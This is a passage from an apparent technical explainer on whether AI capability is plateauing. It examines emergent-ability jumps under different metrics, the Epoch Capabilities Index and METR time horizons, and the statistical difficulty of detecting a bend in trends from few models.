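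From the first row to the second, the model eliminates two of its five mistakes, and its exact-match score rises by less than three points. From the second to the third, it eliminates two more, and the score rises by 32 points, although per-token accuracy improves by the same amount in both steps.

A test with few questions makes the flat stretch before a jump look even flatter. If each answer requires ten correct tokens, a model with 50% accuracy per token has about a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, and it would then seem to have no ability.

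Exact match can also rise very little at first even when the loss follows a scaling law perfectly. Suppose the loss on these answers starts at 0.693 and falls by 30% with every tenfold increase in compute, as the reducible loss does in the 2022 formula. A hundredfold increase in compute then raises exact match from 0.1% to about 3%, a second raises it to 19%, and a third to 44%. Someone who saw only the first hundredfold increase might well mistake the small gain for a plateau.

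But these scores rise faster and faster without jumping. They would appear to jump only if the loss on the task fell more quickly or the models were far apart in size. Schaeffer and colleagues list wide spacing as one cause of apparent jumps, and the models in their main example were widely spaced. The four GPT-3 models they could use had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was 26 times the size of the next.

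They acknowledge that mistakes in real answers are not independent. Their appendix describes one step of the derivation as an approximation that "would make most mathematicians cry". The formula shows the shape of the curve but is not accurate enough to predict a score.

### Testing the argument on arithmetic and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested these GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. With exact-match scoring, scores on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, removed or changed to correct the answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

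Another test kept exact match but used many more questions. Even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell as answers got longer, at roughly the rate the formula predicts. So the small models could do some arithmetic, but the earlier tests had too few questions to detect it.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the jumps others had reported on BIG-Bench appeared under just two of its 39 metrics: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and none otherwise. BIG-Bench often scores the same test in several ways, and the jumps generally did not appear under the other metrics, so the figure doesn't just reflect how often those two metrics are used.

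Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and their error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, the score rose suddenly. Another set of networks recognised handwritten characters, and improved gradually on single characters. When the researchers counted only groups in which every character was right, the score jumped.

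These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the jumps in language models. The paper explicitly leaves open the possibility that some abilities really do emerge. Schaeffer was less cautious when he told Stanford HAI that the apparent jumps exist only because of the choice of metric. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully ruled out emergence.

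The argument that the metric produces the jumps is weaker for multiple-choice tests than for long answers. Credit for a single question does flip from none to full when the model gives the right option a higher probability than the others. But a test score averages hundreds of questions, so it rises gradually if they flip at different scales. It jumps only if many flip at about the same scale, which the scoring rule doesn't explain.

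Even if exact match is a bad way to detect progress, it may still be the right way to measure usefulness, because a customer who needs correct sums gets almost nothing from a model that averages one wrong digit per answer. The model's accuracy on each digit can therefore improve smoothly while its usefulness to that customer rises suddenly.

### Thresholds in the loss

The best evidence that the metric alone doesn't explain sudden jumps comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and evaluated checkpoints on 12 English and Chinese tests. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. All the models had the same training data, tokenizer and architecture, so their losses were comparable.

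Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually rather than jumping.

To check whether scoring had caused the bend, Du and colleagues measured two continuous quantities on MMLU and C-Eval. One was the probability the model gave to the right option, which showed the same threshold. The other was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. For each question, it is

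Brier score = Σ (yⱼ − pⱼ)²

where pⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j, and yⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better.

The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. On a four-option test, a model that always puts all its probability on option A is right a quarter of the time and averages 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, although neither model has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model has learned something about them, and the models got below 0.75 only after passing the threshold.

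Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the four BIG-Bench tests on which Schaeffer and colleagues had turned LaMDA's jumps into smooth curves by using Brier scores. If the published scores were already divided by the number of options, as Du and colleagues suspect, only the largest model beat uniform guessing. The smaller models would then have improved smoothly mostly by becoming less overconfident.

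The probability of the right answer can mislead in a similar way. In an earlier study, this probability rose smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tests, but the wrong options became more likely too, and the probabilities of right and wrong options diverged only near the end of training. A model that learns what answers generally look like will improve on this measure before it can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

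Du and colleagues showed that a threshold can remain when the metric changes, but only on two multiple-choice exams. They measured GSM8K only by exact match, so the length of the answers could still explain the flat stretch there. Part of the MMLU threshold may also come from the question format, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that training models on such questions made scores start rising at a much smaller scale. The threshold value of 2.2 applies only to models with this tokenizer and training data.

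The loss kept falling while MMLU scores stayed flat. A developer who tracked only MMLU would have seen a plateau and thought that training had stopped helping, even though the models were getting closer to the point where their scores would rise. However, Du and colleagues warn that larger models may not bring any new thresholds.

### One recipe, two outcomes

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) propose that some jumps are real but partly due to chance. Changing the random seed usually moves most scores by a few points around an average. On some tasks, however, they found that runs with the same recipe split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed.

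In their main experiment, they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the accuracies formed two clusters, one low and one high. As the models grew, the share of runs in the high cluster rose fairly gradually, and so did the average accuracy. But the most common accuracy jumped once the high cluster contained more runs than the low one.

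Suppose, for example, that a successful run scores 80%, a failed run scores 5%, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average over many runs rises steadily from 12.5% to 72.5%. A developer who trains only one model at each size doesn't see that average and might get 5%, 5%, 5%, 80% and 80%, which looks like a sudden jump at the fourth size. One developer in ten would get a failed run at the largest size and might conclude that scaling had stopped working for this ability.

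Exact match could have produced the two clusters artificially, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous metric. They took the loss on each answer's worst token and averaged it over the test questions. The worst token is the relevant one because a single wrong token fails exact match. A slightly better prediction of that token gives a slightly lower loss, so this metric, unlike exact match, can't split similar models into two groups. The two clusters still appeared with this metric.

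The high cluster did appear suddenly, first at three layers in one series of models and at two attention heads per layer in another. Models with only one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. Learning this skill does seem to require a minimum size, but that size is well below the one at which most runs succeed, so a chart with one run per size would put the threshold too high.

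Zhao and colleagues also tested larger models, starting from pretrained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 random starts for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, the smaller model's runs split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring at or above 25%, the level of random guessing. The larger model's runs all scored about 25% or more.

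The two groups remained when the researchers measured loss on MMLU instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). The training loss of the same 80 runs had a single smooth peak, so nobody could have identified the failed runs from it. A normal loss curve therefore doesn't rule out an unlucky result on a particular ability.

A score near 0% on a four-option test means that the model isn't giving valid answers at all. The groups therefore differed mostly in whether the model had relearned the answer format, which is a much smaller matter than knowledge of law or physics. It is also unclear how often normal pretraining splits this way, though Van der Wal and colleagues' runs, with ten seeds per model size, suggest that it usually doesn't. According to the summary of those runs in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026),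 abilities generally appeared at similar stages of training, although a few runs differed a lot.

### Progress that cancels out

Wu and Lo's forecasts showed that a flat average can hide opposite trends on easy and hard questions. Suppose half the questions in a four-option test are easy and half are hard. A larger model raises the score on the easy half from 30% to 38% but lowers it on the hard half from 20% to 12%. The total stays at 25%, the score expected from guessing, so both models seem to be guessing.

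Wu and Lo divided MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. On the hardest questions, models got worse with scale and then better, which is called U-shaped scaling. On the easiest, they got better, then worse, and then steadily better. The total score began to rise sharply at roughly the point where scores on the easy questions began to rise again.

They suggest that on the hard questions, models first learn a simpler task that leads to the wrong answer, such as answering the earlier question about heat as if the word "doesn't" were missing, so their scores fall for a while as they learn more.

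They avoided the problem that Du and colleagues found in the Brier score by using only the probability of the right option, as a share of the probability given to all the options. On this continuous metric, the jump on a Persian question-answering test became a smooth rise, but scores on MMLU and an arithmetic test still rose sharply past a threshold.

Part of the cancelling may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They ranked difficulty by how well the models below the threshold had done, and then plotted the same models' results. Suppose the larger of those models were more confident but no more accurate, and the models tended to share the same guesses. Questions where the shared guesses were right would count as easy and show rising scores, and the rest would count as hard and show falling scores. Ranking the questions with a separate set of models would remove this doubt. Wu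 and Lo studied six multiple-choice tests this way, and they don't claim that the pattern holds for every jump.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Recent reviews have not settled the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* still calls emergent abilities one of the most interesting results of scaling, but notes that researchers dispute how sudden they are. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others, and gives the two-peaked results across seeds as an example of a jump that remains.

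Exact-match scoring and short tests explain the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic scores well, and probably explain those on many other tests with long answers. They do not explain the thresholds on MMLU and C-Eval, or the split between runs in Zhao and colleagues' addition models.

Research on the inner workings of models also suggests that some changes are abrupt. Barez and colleagues describe a 2022 study of induction heads, the parts of a model that help it continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting "C" after "A B C A B". In the models studied, induction heads formed in a narrow window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text, and the training loss showed a small bump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, the improvement came earlier. The choice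 of test metric could not have produced this change, but it happened within single runs and very early in training, so it is weak evidence about jumps between successive frontier models.

Forecasting a jump is still difficult. One method that Barez and colleagues describe fine-tunes small models on the task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. Researchers measured how the capability level at which the ability appears shifts with the amount of fine-tuning data, and used this to predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. That range is useful but smaller than the gap between the largest GPT-3 model and PaLM, which used about eight times as much compute.

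### What to check before calling a flat score a plateau

The easiest check is to give partial credit. In arithmetic, researchers can count correct digits, and in programming they can count the hidden tests a solution passes. In the ten-token example, partial credit would have shown the mistakes falling from five to three while exact match barely moved. Outsiders can also rescore the models' answers this way if they have them.

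The log-probability of the correct answer, like the bits per byte in two-stage forecasts, can improve before a model gets any answers right. For multiple-choice questions, researchers should compare the right option's probability with those of the wrong options, because it can rise without any gain in knowledge. Developers can do this more easily than outsiders because it requires access to the model's probabilities.

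Evaluators should also split the results by difficulty, as ranked by people or by models outside the comparison. If easy questions are improving while hard ones get worse, the flat average is of very little use for predicting how the next model will perform.

If partial credit and log-probability are also flat, the loss on held-out text matters more. If the loss is still falling as forecast, pretraining is working, and the ability either has a threshold that the models haven't reached or won't come from more scale at all. A flat score is consistent with both. If the loss is also above its forecast, a true shortfall or a bad run becomes much more likely.

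A single flat exact-match curve is especially poor evidence of a plateau if someone picked it after seeing the results. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench alone has at least 220 tests, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families, so some combinations will show a jump by chance. Others will be flat by chance, and someone looking for a plateau could find plenty of them.

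## Do combined capability scores avoid the ceiling problem?

Scores on a single test can stay flat because the test is too easy, too hard or badly scored. Researchers therefore combine many tests into one score, so that harder tests can still show progress after models score near the maximum on the easier ones. This avoids the ceiling of any one test, but the combined score still has a ceiling, set by the hardest tests in the collection.

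### Linking an easy test to a hard one

The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They apply the logistic curve σ, used earlier for single questions, to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and steepness. A score of 50% again means ability equals difficulty. On a steep benchmark, scores rise from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of ability.

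Software then looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the real scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Hardly any model had scores on every benchmark, but enough had scores on several to link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume a trend over time.

Suppose three models take two tests of 100 questions each. To fix the scale, we set the easier test's difficulty to 0 and its steepness to 1.

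| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Fitted ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 2% | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 2.0 |
| New | 99% | 73% | 5.1 |

The easy test puts the old model at 0 and the middle one at 2.0, the natural logarithm of its odds of success (88 to 12). The log odds of these two models differ by 1.9 on the hard test, so that test's steepness is 1.9/2.0, or about 0.95. The middle model's 12% places it 2.1 units below the hard test's difficulty, which is therefore about 4.1. The new model's 73% places it 1.0 above that, at 5.1. Progress seems to slow on the easy test alone, where the gains are 38 points and then 11, but fitted ability rises by 2.0 and then 3.1.

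This calculation leaves out the new model's score on the easy test because a saturated test adds almost no information about ability. For example, abilities of 4.3 and 6.0 would give expected scores of 98.6% and 99.8% on it. The new model's estimated ability would be 4.3 if the old model had got one question right on the hard test instead of two, and 6.0 if it had got three right. A lucky guess by the weakest model can therefore change the estimated size of the latest step. No single question matters that much in the real fit, but Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well.

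The published ECI now uses 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI also computes separate versions for software and mathematics. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the ECI scale. On the original scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or very roughly 13 ECI points. Anthropic's version, the AECI, draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to notes titled *Epoch AI*. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

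The index is "saturation-proof", as the announcement also calls it, only while someone keeps adding tests that the best models fail. Without the hard test in the example, the new model's ability could be almost anything above 4.

### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizon uses similar statistics but expresses the result as a length of time. METR has people with relevant skills attempt each task, typically about four times, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each AI model then tries each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

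log odds of success = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is the task's length in minutes, and the constants a and b describe the model. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model has even odds of success, which is t = 2^(a/b). If a is 6 and b is 1, the horizon is 64 minutes. The model then succeeds on 80% of tasks that are about 24 minutes long, 73% of 32-minute tasks and 27% of 128-minute tasks. The horizon describes how difficult the work is, and the model may finish it much faster than a person would.

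The newest figures are in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The update also covers a separate capability index called the MCI.

Time horizons are getting harder to measure. METR's earlier set of 228 tasks had too few long ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a METR researcher discusses Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures left, the results put almost no upper limit on the estimate.

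Repeating the runs doesn't help much. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the 60% expected if the attempts were independent, so eight attempts at one long task give far less information than one attempt at each of eight different long tasks.

The choice of statistical method also matters more near the ceiling. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted constants from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for older models less. A correction like that could create or remove an apparent slowdown in growth.

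The November update therefore adds much longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive, since two attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. The update also includes work that software can't easily mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure doesn't reflect either weakness.

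### Straight lines and curves from the same data

ECI charts show a fairly straight line over time, while time horizons grow exponentially. As with accuracy per step and task length, both can describe the same progress. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability score predicts its time horizon well (R² = 0.85) with the formula

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

| Model | Ability score | Horizon from the formula |
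|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 23 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 2.65 | 3 hours |

The two steps are almost equal in ability, at 0.49 and 0.56 units. In minutes, the later step is about eight times as large.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that neither chart has the right vertical axis. To say that progress has slowed, we need a scale like Celsius, where each unit always means the same amount, and nobody has such a scale for AI capability. Lewis notes that if capability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) would exceed all earlier progress combined.

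ECI's units come from the logistic curve. At a steepness of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is worth one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% is worth two. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores equally well. Lewis accepts that such choices mostly change the gaps between neighbouring models, not the broad trend. If the best models stop improving altogether, the trend is flat on any scale that keeps them in the same order. The objection is much more serious for a partial slowdown, which may appear on one reasonable scale but not on another.

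The same problem affects claims of a speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on the ECI since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before (interval 1.3 to 3 times). This comparison assumes that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on.

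METR's time-horizon formula assumes that task difficulty for AI models rises in a straight line with the logarithm of task length. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a model crossing the flat region seems to leap ahead. If difficulty rose unusually steeply somewhere among the longer tasks, horizons would seem to stall there while ability kept growing.

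They also plotted the fitted abilities without converting them to minutes. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's original chart. The flat region is small compared with the whole range, so METR's chart seems to represent ability on these tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

### Tests written for the models of the day

Benchmark designers aim for tests that separate current models, since a test that every model passes or every model fails is no use to them. Lewis points out that this could hide a plateau. If progress slowed, designers might respond with tests that are only slightly harder but much steeper, meaning that scores rise faster with ability. Half a unit of ability raises a score from 50% to 62% on a test with a steepness of 1, and from 50% to 88% on a test with a steepness of 4. The new tests would then show large gains from small improvements.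 Conversely, tests that are harder and cover a wider range of ability could make an acceleration look like steady progress.

The steepness term should correct for this, but it does so reliably only if all benchmark curves have the same basic shape and differ just in position and steepness, which Lewis doubts.

Ho and colleagues checked in two ways whether their choice of benchmarks affected the trend. They dropped random groups of benchmarks 100 times, and the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the fits. They also compared benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with the rest. Estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the published ones, which equals less than three months of progress and could be due to chance. So the trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks or on obvious training for them, but dropping benchmarks at random can't expose a bias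 that all of them share.

Combined scores are probably biased towards tasks that software can mark. Epoch AI found speed-ups in three capability measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covered other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found broadly similar trends in noisier data. A critic quoted by Transformer replied that many of these benchmarks have the same faults as METR's own, including guessed task lengths, unrealistic tasks and developers who train for them. If so, the agreement between the benchmarks is weaker evidence than it appears.

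A combined score also hides specialisation. Claude models do better than their overall score predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A developer's combined score could stall if it moved its effort from programming to images and the score was based mostly on programming tests.

### How much the human times matter

The human times are estimates too. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of METR's tasks, the length is an expert's estimate because METR had no valid measurement. The other lengths come only from people who succeeded at the task.

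ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from November 2026, carried this uncertainty through to the results:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Shift all times by the typical difference between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter |
| Take failed human attempts into account | 28–47% longer |

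The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because multiplying every task length by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. A claim that models can do 27 hours of work is therefore much less certain than a claim that their horizons are still growing at the usual rate.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one error that would change the slope of the trend line. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than a person of ordinary skill would need. Recent models' horizons would then be underestimated, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

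The definition of a horizon matters far more than the human times do. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

### Much shorter tasks inside companies

Even a well-measured benchmark horizon may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizons implied by the models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also estimates that the best model of September 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.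 These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that software can mark, while real research is messy. This fits METR's own results on open-ended work, and it is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can take over three days of someone's job.

The exact ratios are less reliable, partly because the benchmark side of the comparison is extrapolated from ECI scores. The 80% horizon is also a weak part of the method. METR (2026) fits the whole success curve with two constants, so better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

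Critics have told Naam that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If 15% were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With the curve from the earlier example (b = 1), that would make its 80% horizon 2.6 times shorter. If more than 20% were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any task length. Impossible tasks could account for a large part of the gap, but only if they were quite common.

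A constant gap, however large, wouldn't affect the search for a plateau, since both lines would rise at the same rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If this continues, usefulness at work could level off while benchmark horizons keep doubling. But four months is a short time, and employees may give models harder work as they improve, which would hold the internal figure down.

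### Which plateaus a combined score can show

A combined score is good for spotting false plateaus caused by one saturated test. It can also help identify a real plateau. If the best models stopped gaining across many kinds of test while many hard questions remained unsolved, then finished models would have stopped improving at the kind of work those tests cover.

Faulty questions in the hardest tests can create a false plateau in combined scores too, because the formula doesn't account for the lower ceiling they cause. If a fifth of the questions on the hard test in the example were impossible, the new model's ability would be about 6.2 instead of 5.1. As models approached the true maximum of 80%, their fitted abilities would bunch together even if their real abilities kept growing.

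The more worrying failure is a plateau in returns to compute that the score misses. Post-training can raise the score while pretraining stalls, as the earlier comparison of loss with AECI showed. Better algorithms can hide a shortfall too. Ho and colleagues separated their effect from that of compute with

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units of ability. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.3 units a year, more than half of the total gain of 0.55. So if extra compute had stopped helping altogether, the best models would still have improved by about 0.3 units a year, and the chart would have shown a slower rise instead of a flat line. The estimate is very uncertain, with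 a range from 0.1 to 0.5.

A plateau in the strict sense would appear as a fall in k. The gain from ten times the compute was 0.41 units for the first Llama family, 0.46 for Llama 2 and 0.28 for Llama 3.1. Each family had only four models, and Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure because they can't explain it, so the drop is weak evidence of a plateau.

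## How many models does it take to detect a bend in the trend?

The apparent drop in returns for Llama 3.1 came from a family of only three models. Charts of progress over time often rely on series nearly as short. If the yearly rate of progress halved, or sped up by an equal amount, a year of releases would probably not show the change.

### How uncertain a slope is

When a researcher plots capability scores against release dates and fits a straight line, the standard error of its slope is

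SE = s / √[Σ(x − x̄)²]

Here s is the noise, the typical distance of a score from the line. Each x is a model's release date in years, and x̄ is the average date. The sum is larger when there are more models or their dates are further apart.

Say the best models have been gaining 15 points a year, and a company then releases four evenly spaced models, with a year between the first and the last. They lie 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 of a year from the midpoint, so the squares of those distances add up to 0.556. With noise of 3 points, the standard error of the fitted trend is 3/√0.556, or about 4.0 points a year. If the true trend has halved, the drop of 7.5 points a year is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of about two.

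Noise of 3 points is plausible for the ECI. In Epoch AI's table, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, with an interval from 146.6 to 152.6. The standard deviation of the measurement error is therefore below 2.7 points, but models also scatter around a trend for other reasons, such as their size.

| Evenly spaced models | Period | Standard error of the slope | A halving, in standard errors | Chance of detecting it |
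|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 months | 4.0 | 1.9 | 46% |
| 6 | 12 months | 3.6 | 2.1 | 55% |
| 12 | 12 months | 2.8 | 2.7 | 78% |
| 4 | 18 months | 2.7 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 6 | 18 months | 2.4 | 3.1 | 88% |

Four models over eighteen months are slightly more informative than twelve models in one year. Waiting is usually a better way to find out whether progress has slowed than adding every minor release to the chart.

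These figures are optimistic because they assume that the researcher knows the old trend and the noise exactly. If the old trend also comes from four models in a year, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points, and a halving is only 1.3 standard errors. If the researcher has to estimate the noise from the same four scores, the threshold for statistical significance rises from about 2 standard errors to 4.3, or 17 points a year, which even a complete halt would not reach.

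Under the formula, a slowdown from 15 to 7.5 points a year is exactly as hard to detect as a speed-up from 15 to 22.5. But people tend to talk about doublings and halvings, and a doubling changes the slope by 15 points instead of 7.5. A chart can therefore be good enough to detect a doubling but not a halving.

OpenAI's releases in late 2025, for example, span too short a period to show whether progress slowed. GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 came out between August and December and score 150.0, 150.3, 150.3 and 152.0 on the ECI. A line through them rises by 4.7 points a year, a third of the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the best reasoning models since September 2024. With noise of 3 points, the standard error of that slope is 11.6 points a year, so the shortfall is less than one standard error.

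### Why a bend always improves the fit

A line with one trend break has the formula

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − k)

where t is time, k is the date of the break and c is the change in slope. If c is zero, this is an ordinary straight line. The fitting software can always choose that option, so the best line with a bend fits at least as well as the best line without one. With noisy scores it will nearly always fit better, even if nothing has changed.

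Choosing the date of the bend after seeing the data makes false alarms more likely. A significance test at a date fixed in advance gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If a researcher tried ten dates and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower but still well above 5%. Picking the date by eye has the same effect as trying every date.

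The choice of break date also affects how large the change appears. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated how much its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had bent its AECI trend. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. When the break is so close to the end of the series, the new slope depends almost entirely on the last model.

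One correction is to penalise extra constants. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this with

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + p·ln(n)

where n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared distances from the line, and p is the number of fitted constants. Lower is better. A bend adds two constants, its date and the change in slope, so it wins only if it reduces the squared error enough. With twelve models it must remove at least 34% of the error, and with six at least 45%. The derivation of the BIC assumes a large sample, so for series this short it is a rough guide.

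Another correction is to fit the curve to the early models and see how well it predicts the later ones. A curve whose bend was fitted to noise tends to predict badly. This test is slow to detect a real change, because a curve can't predict a new trend until several models have followed that trend.

### Epoch AI's tests of the 2024 speed-up

Epoch AI fitted trends with a single break and found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, while METR's time horizon began to rise 40% faster in October 2024. Both results show an acceleration, but the dates are six months apart, and the earlier one is five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Reasoning models may still explain most of the change, since the date of a bend is usually much less certain than its existence. Because both measures cover many of the same models, their agreement is weaker evidence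 than two independent results would be.

Epoch AI's report of April 2026 tested how well eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date, predicted later results. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the error on later ones. It then added one model at a time and repeated the process until it had used all the data. The main measure, chosen beforehand, was the average error over the next six months. The report also repeated the ranking with individual models left out, to check whether the top-ranked curve depended on any single model.

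Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on three of the four capability measures (the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics tests). On these measures, reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted about as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

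The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line predicted it best, perhaps because developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a bend.

Cross-validation doesn't remove all hindsight here, because Epoch AI knew about the speed-up when it chose reasoning models as the dividing line. Epoch AI also constrained most of its eight curves so that they could not flatten. Only two, the line with a break and the pair of lines, could represent a slowdown. That is reasonable for a study of whether progress has accelerated, but the same curves would be a poor test for a plateau.

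*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) makes the opposite choice. It fits METR's time horizons with an S-shaped curve:

horizon = γ · σ(δ₁ · date + δ₂)

γ is the level at which the horizon would eventually stop growing, and σ is the logistic function. The main aim is to find the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. The fit uses all the data, because the set is too small to hold any back for testing.

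Well before its inflection point, an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. When the S-curve has reached 5% of its final level, the two differ by only about 5%, so early data contain almost no information about where the ceiling is. An S-curve fit will still produce an inflection point, just as a two-segment fit will still produce a break date. The paper says it is unclear whether progress will plateau. Nine months later, METR still found that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

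### Which models get onto the chart

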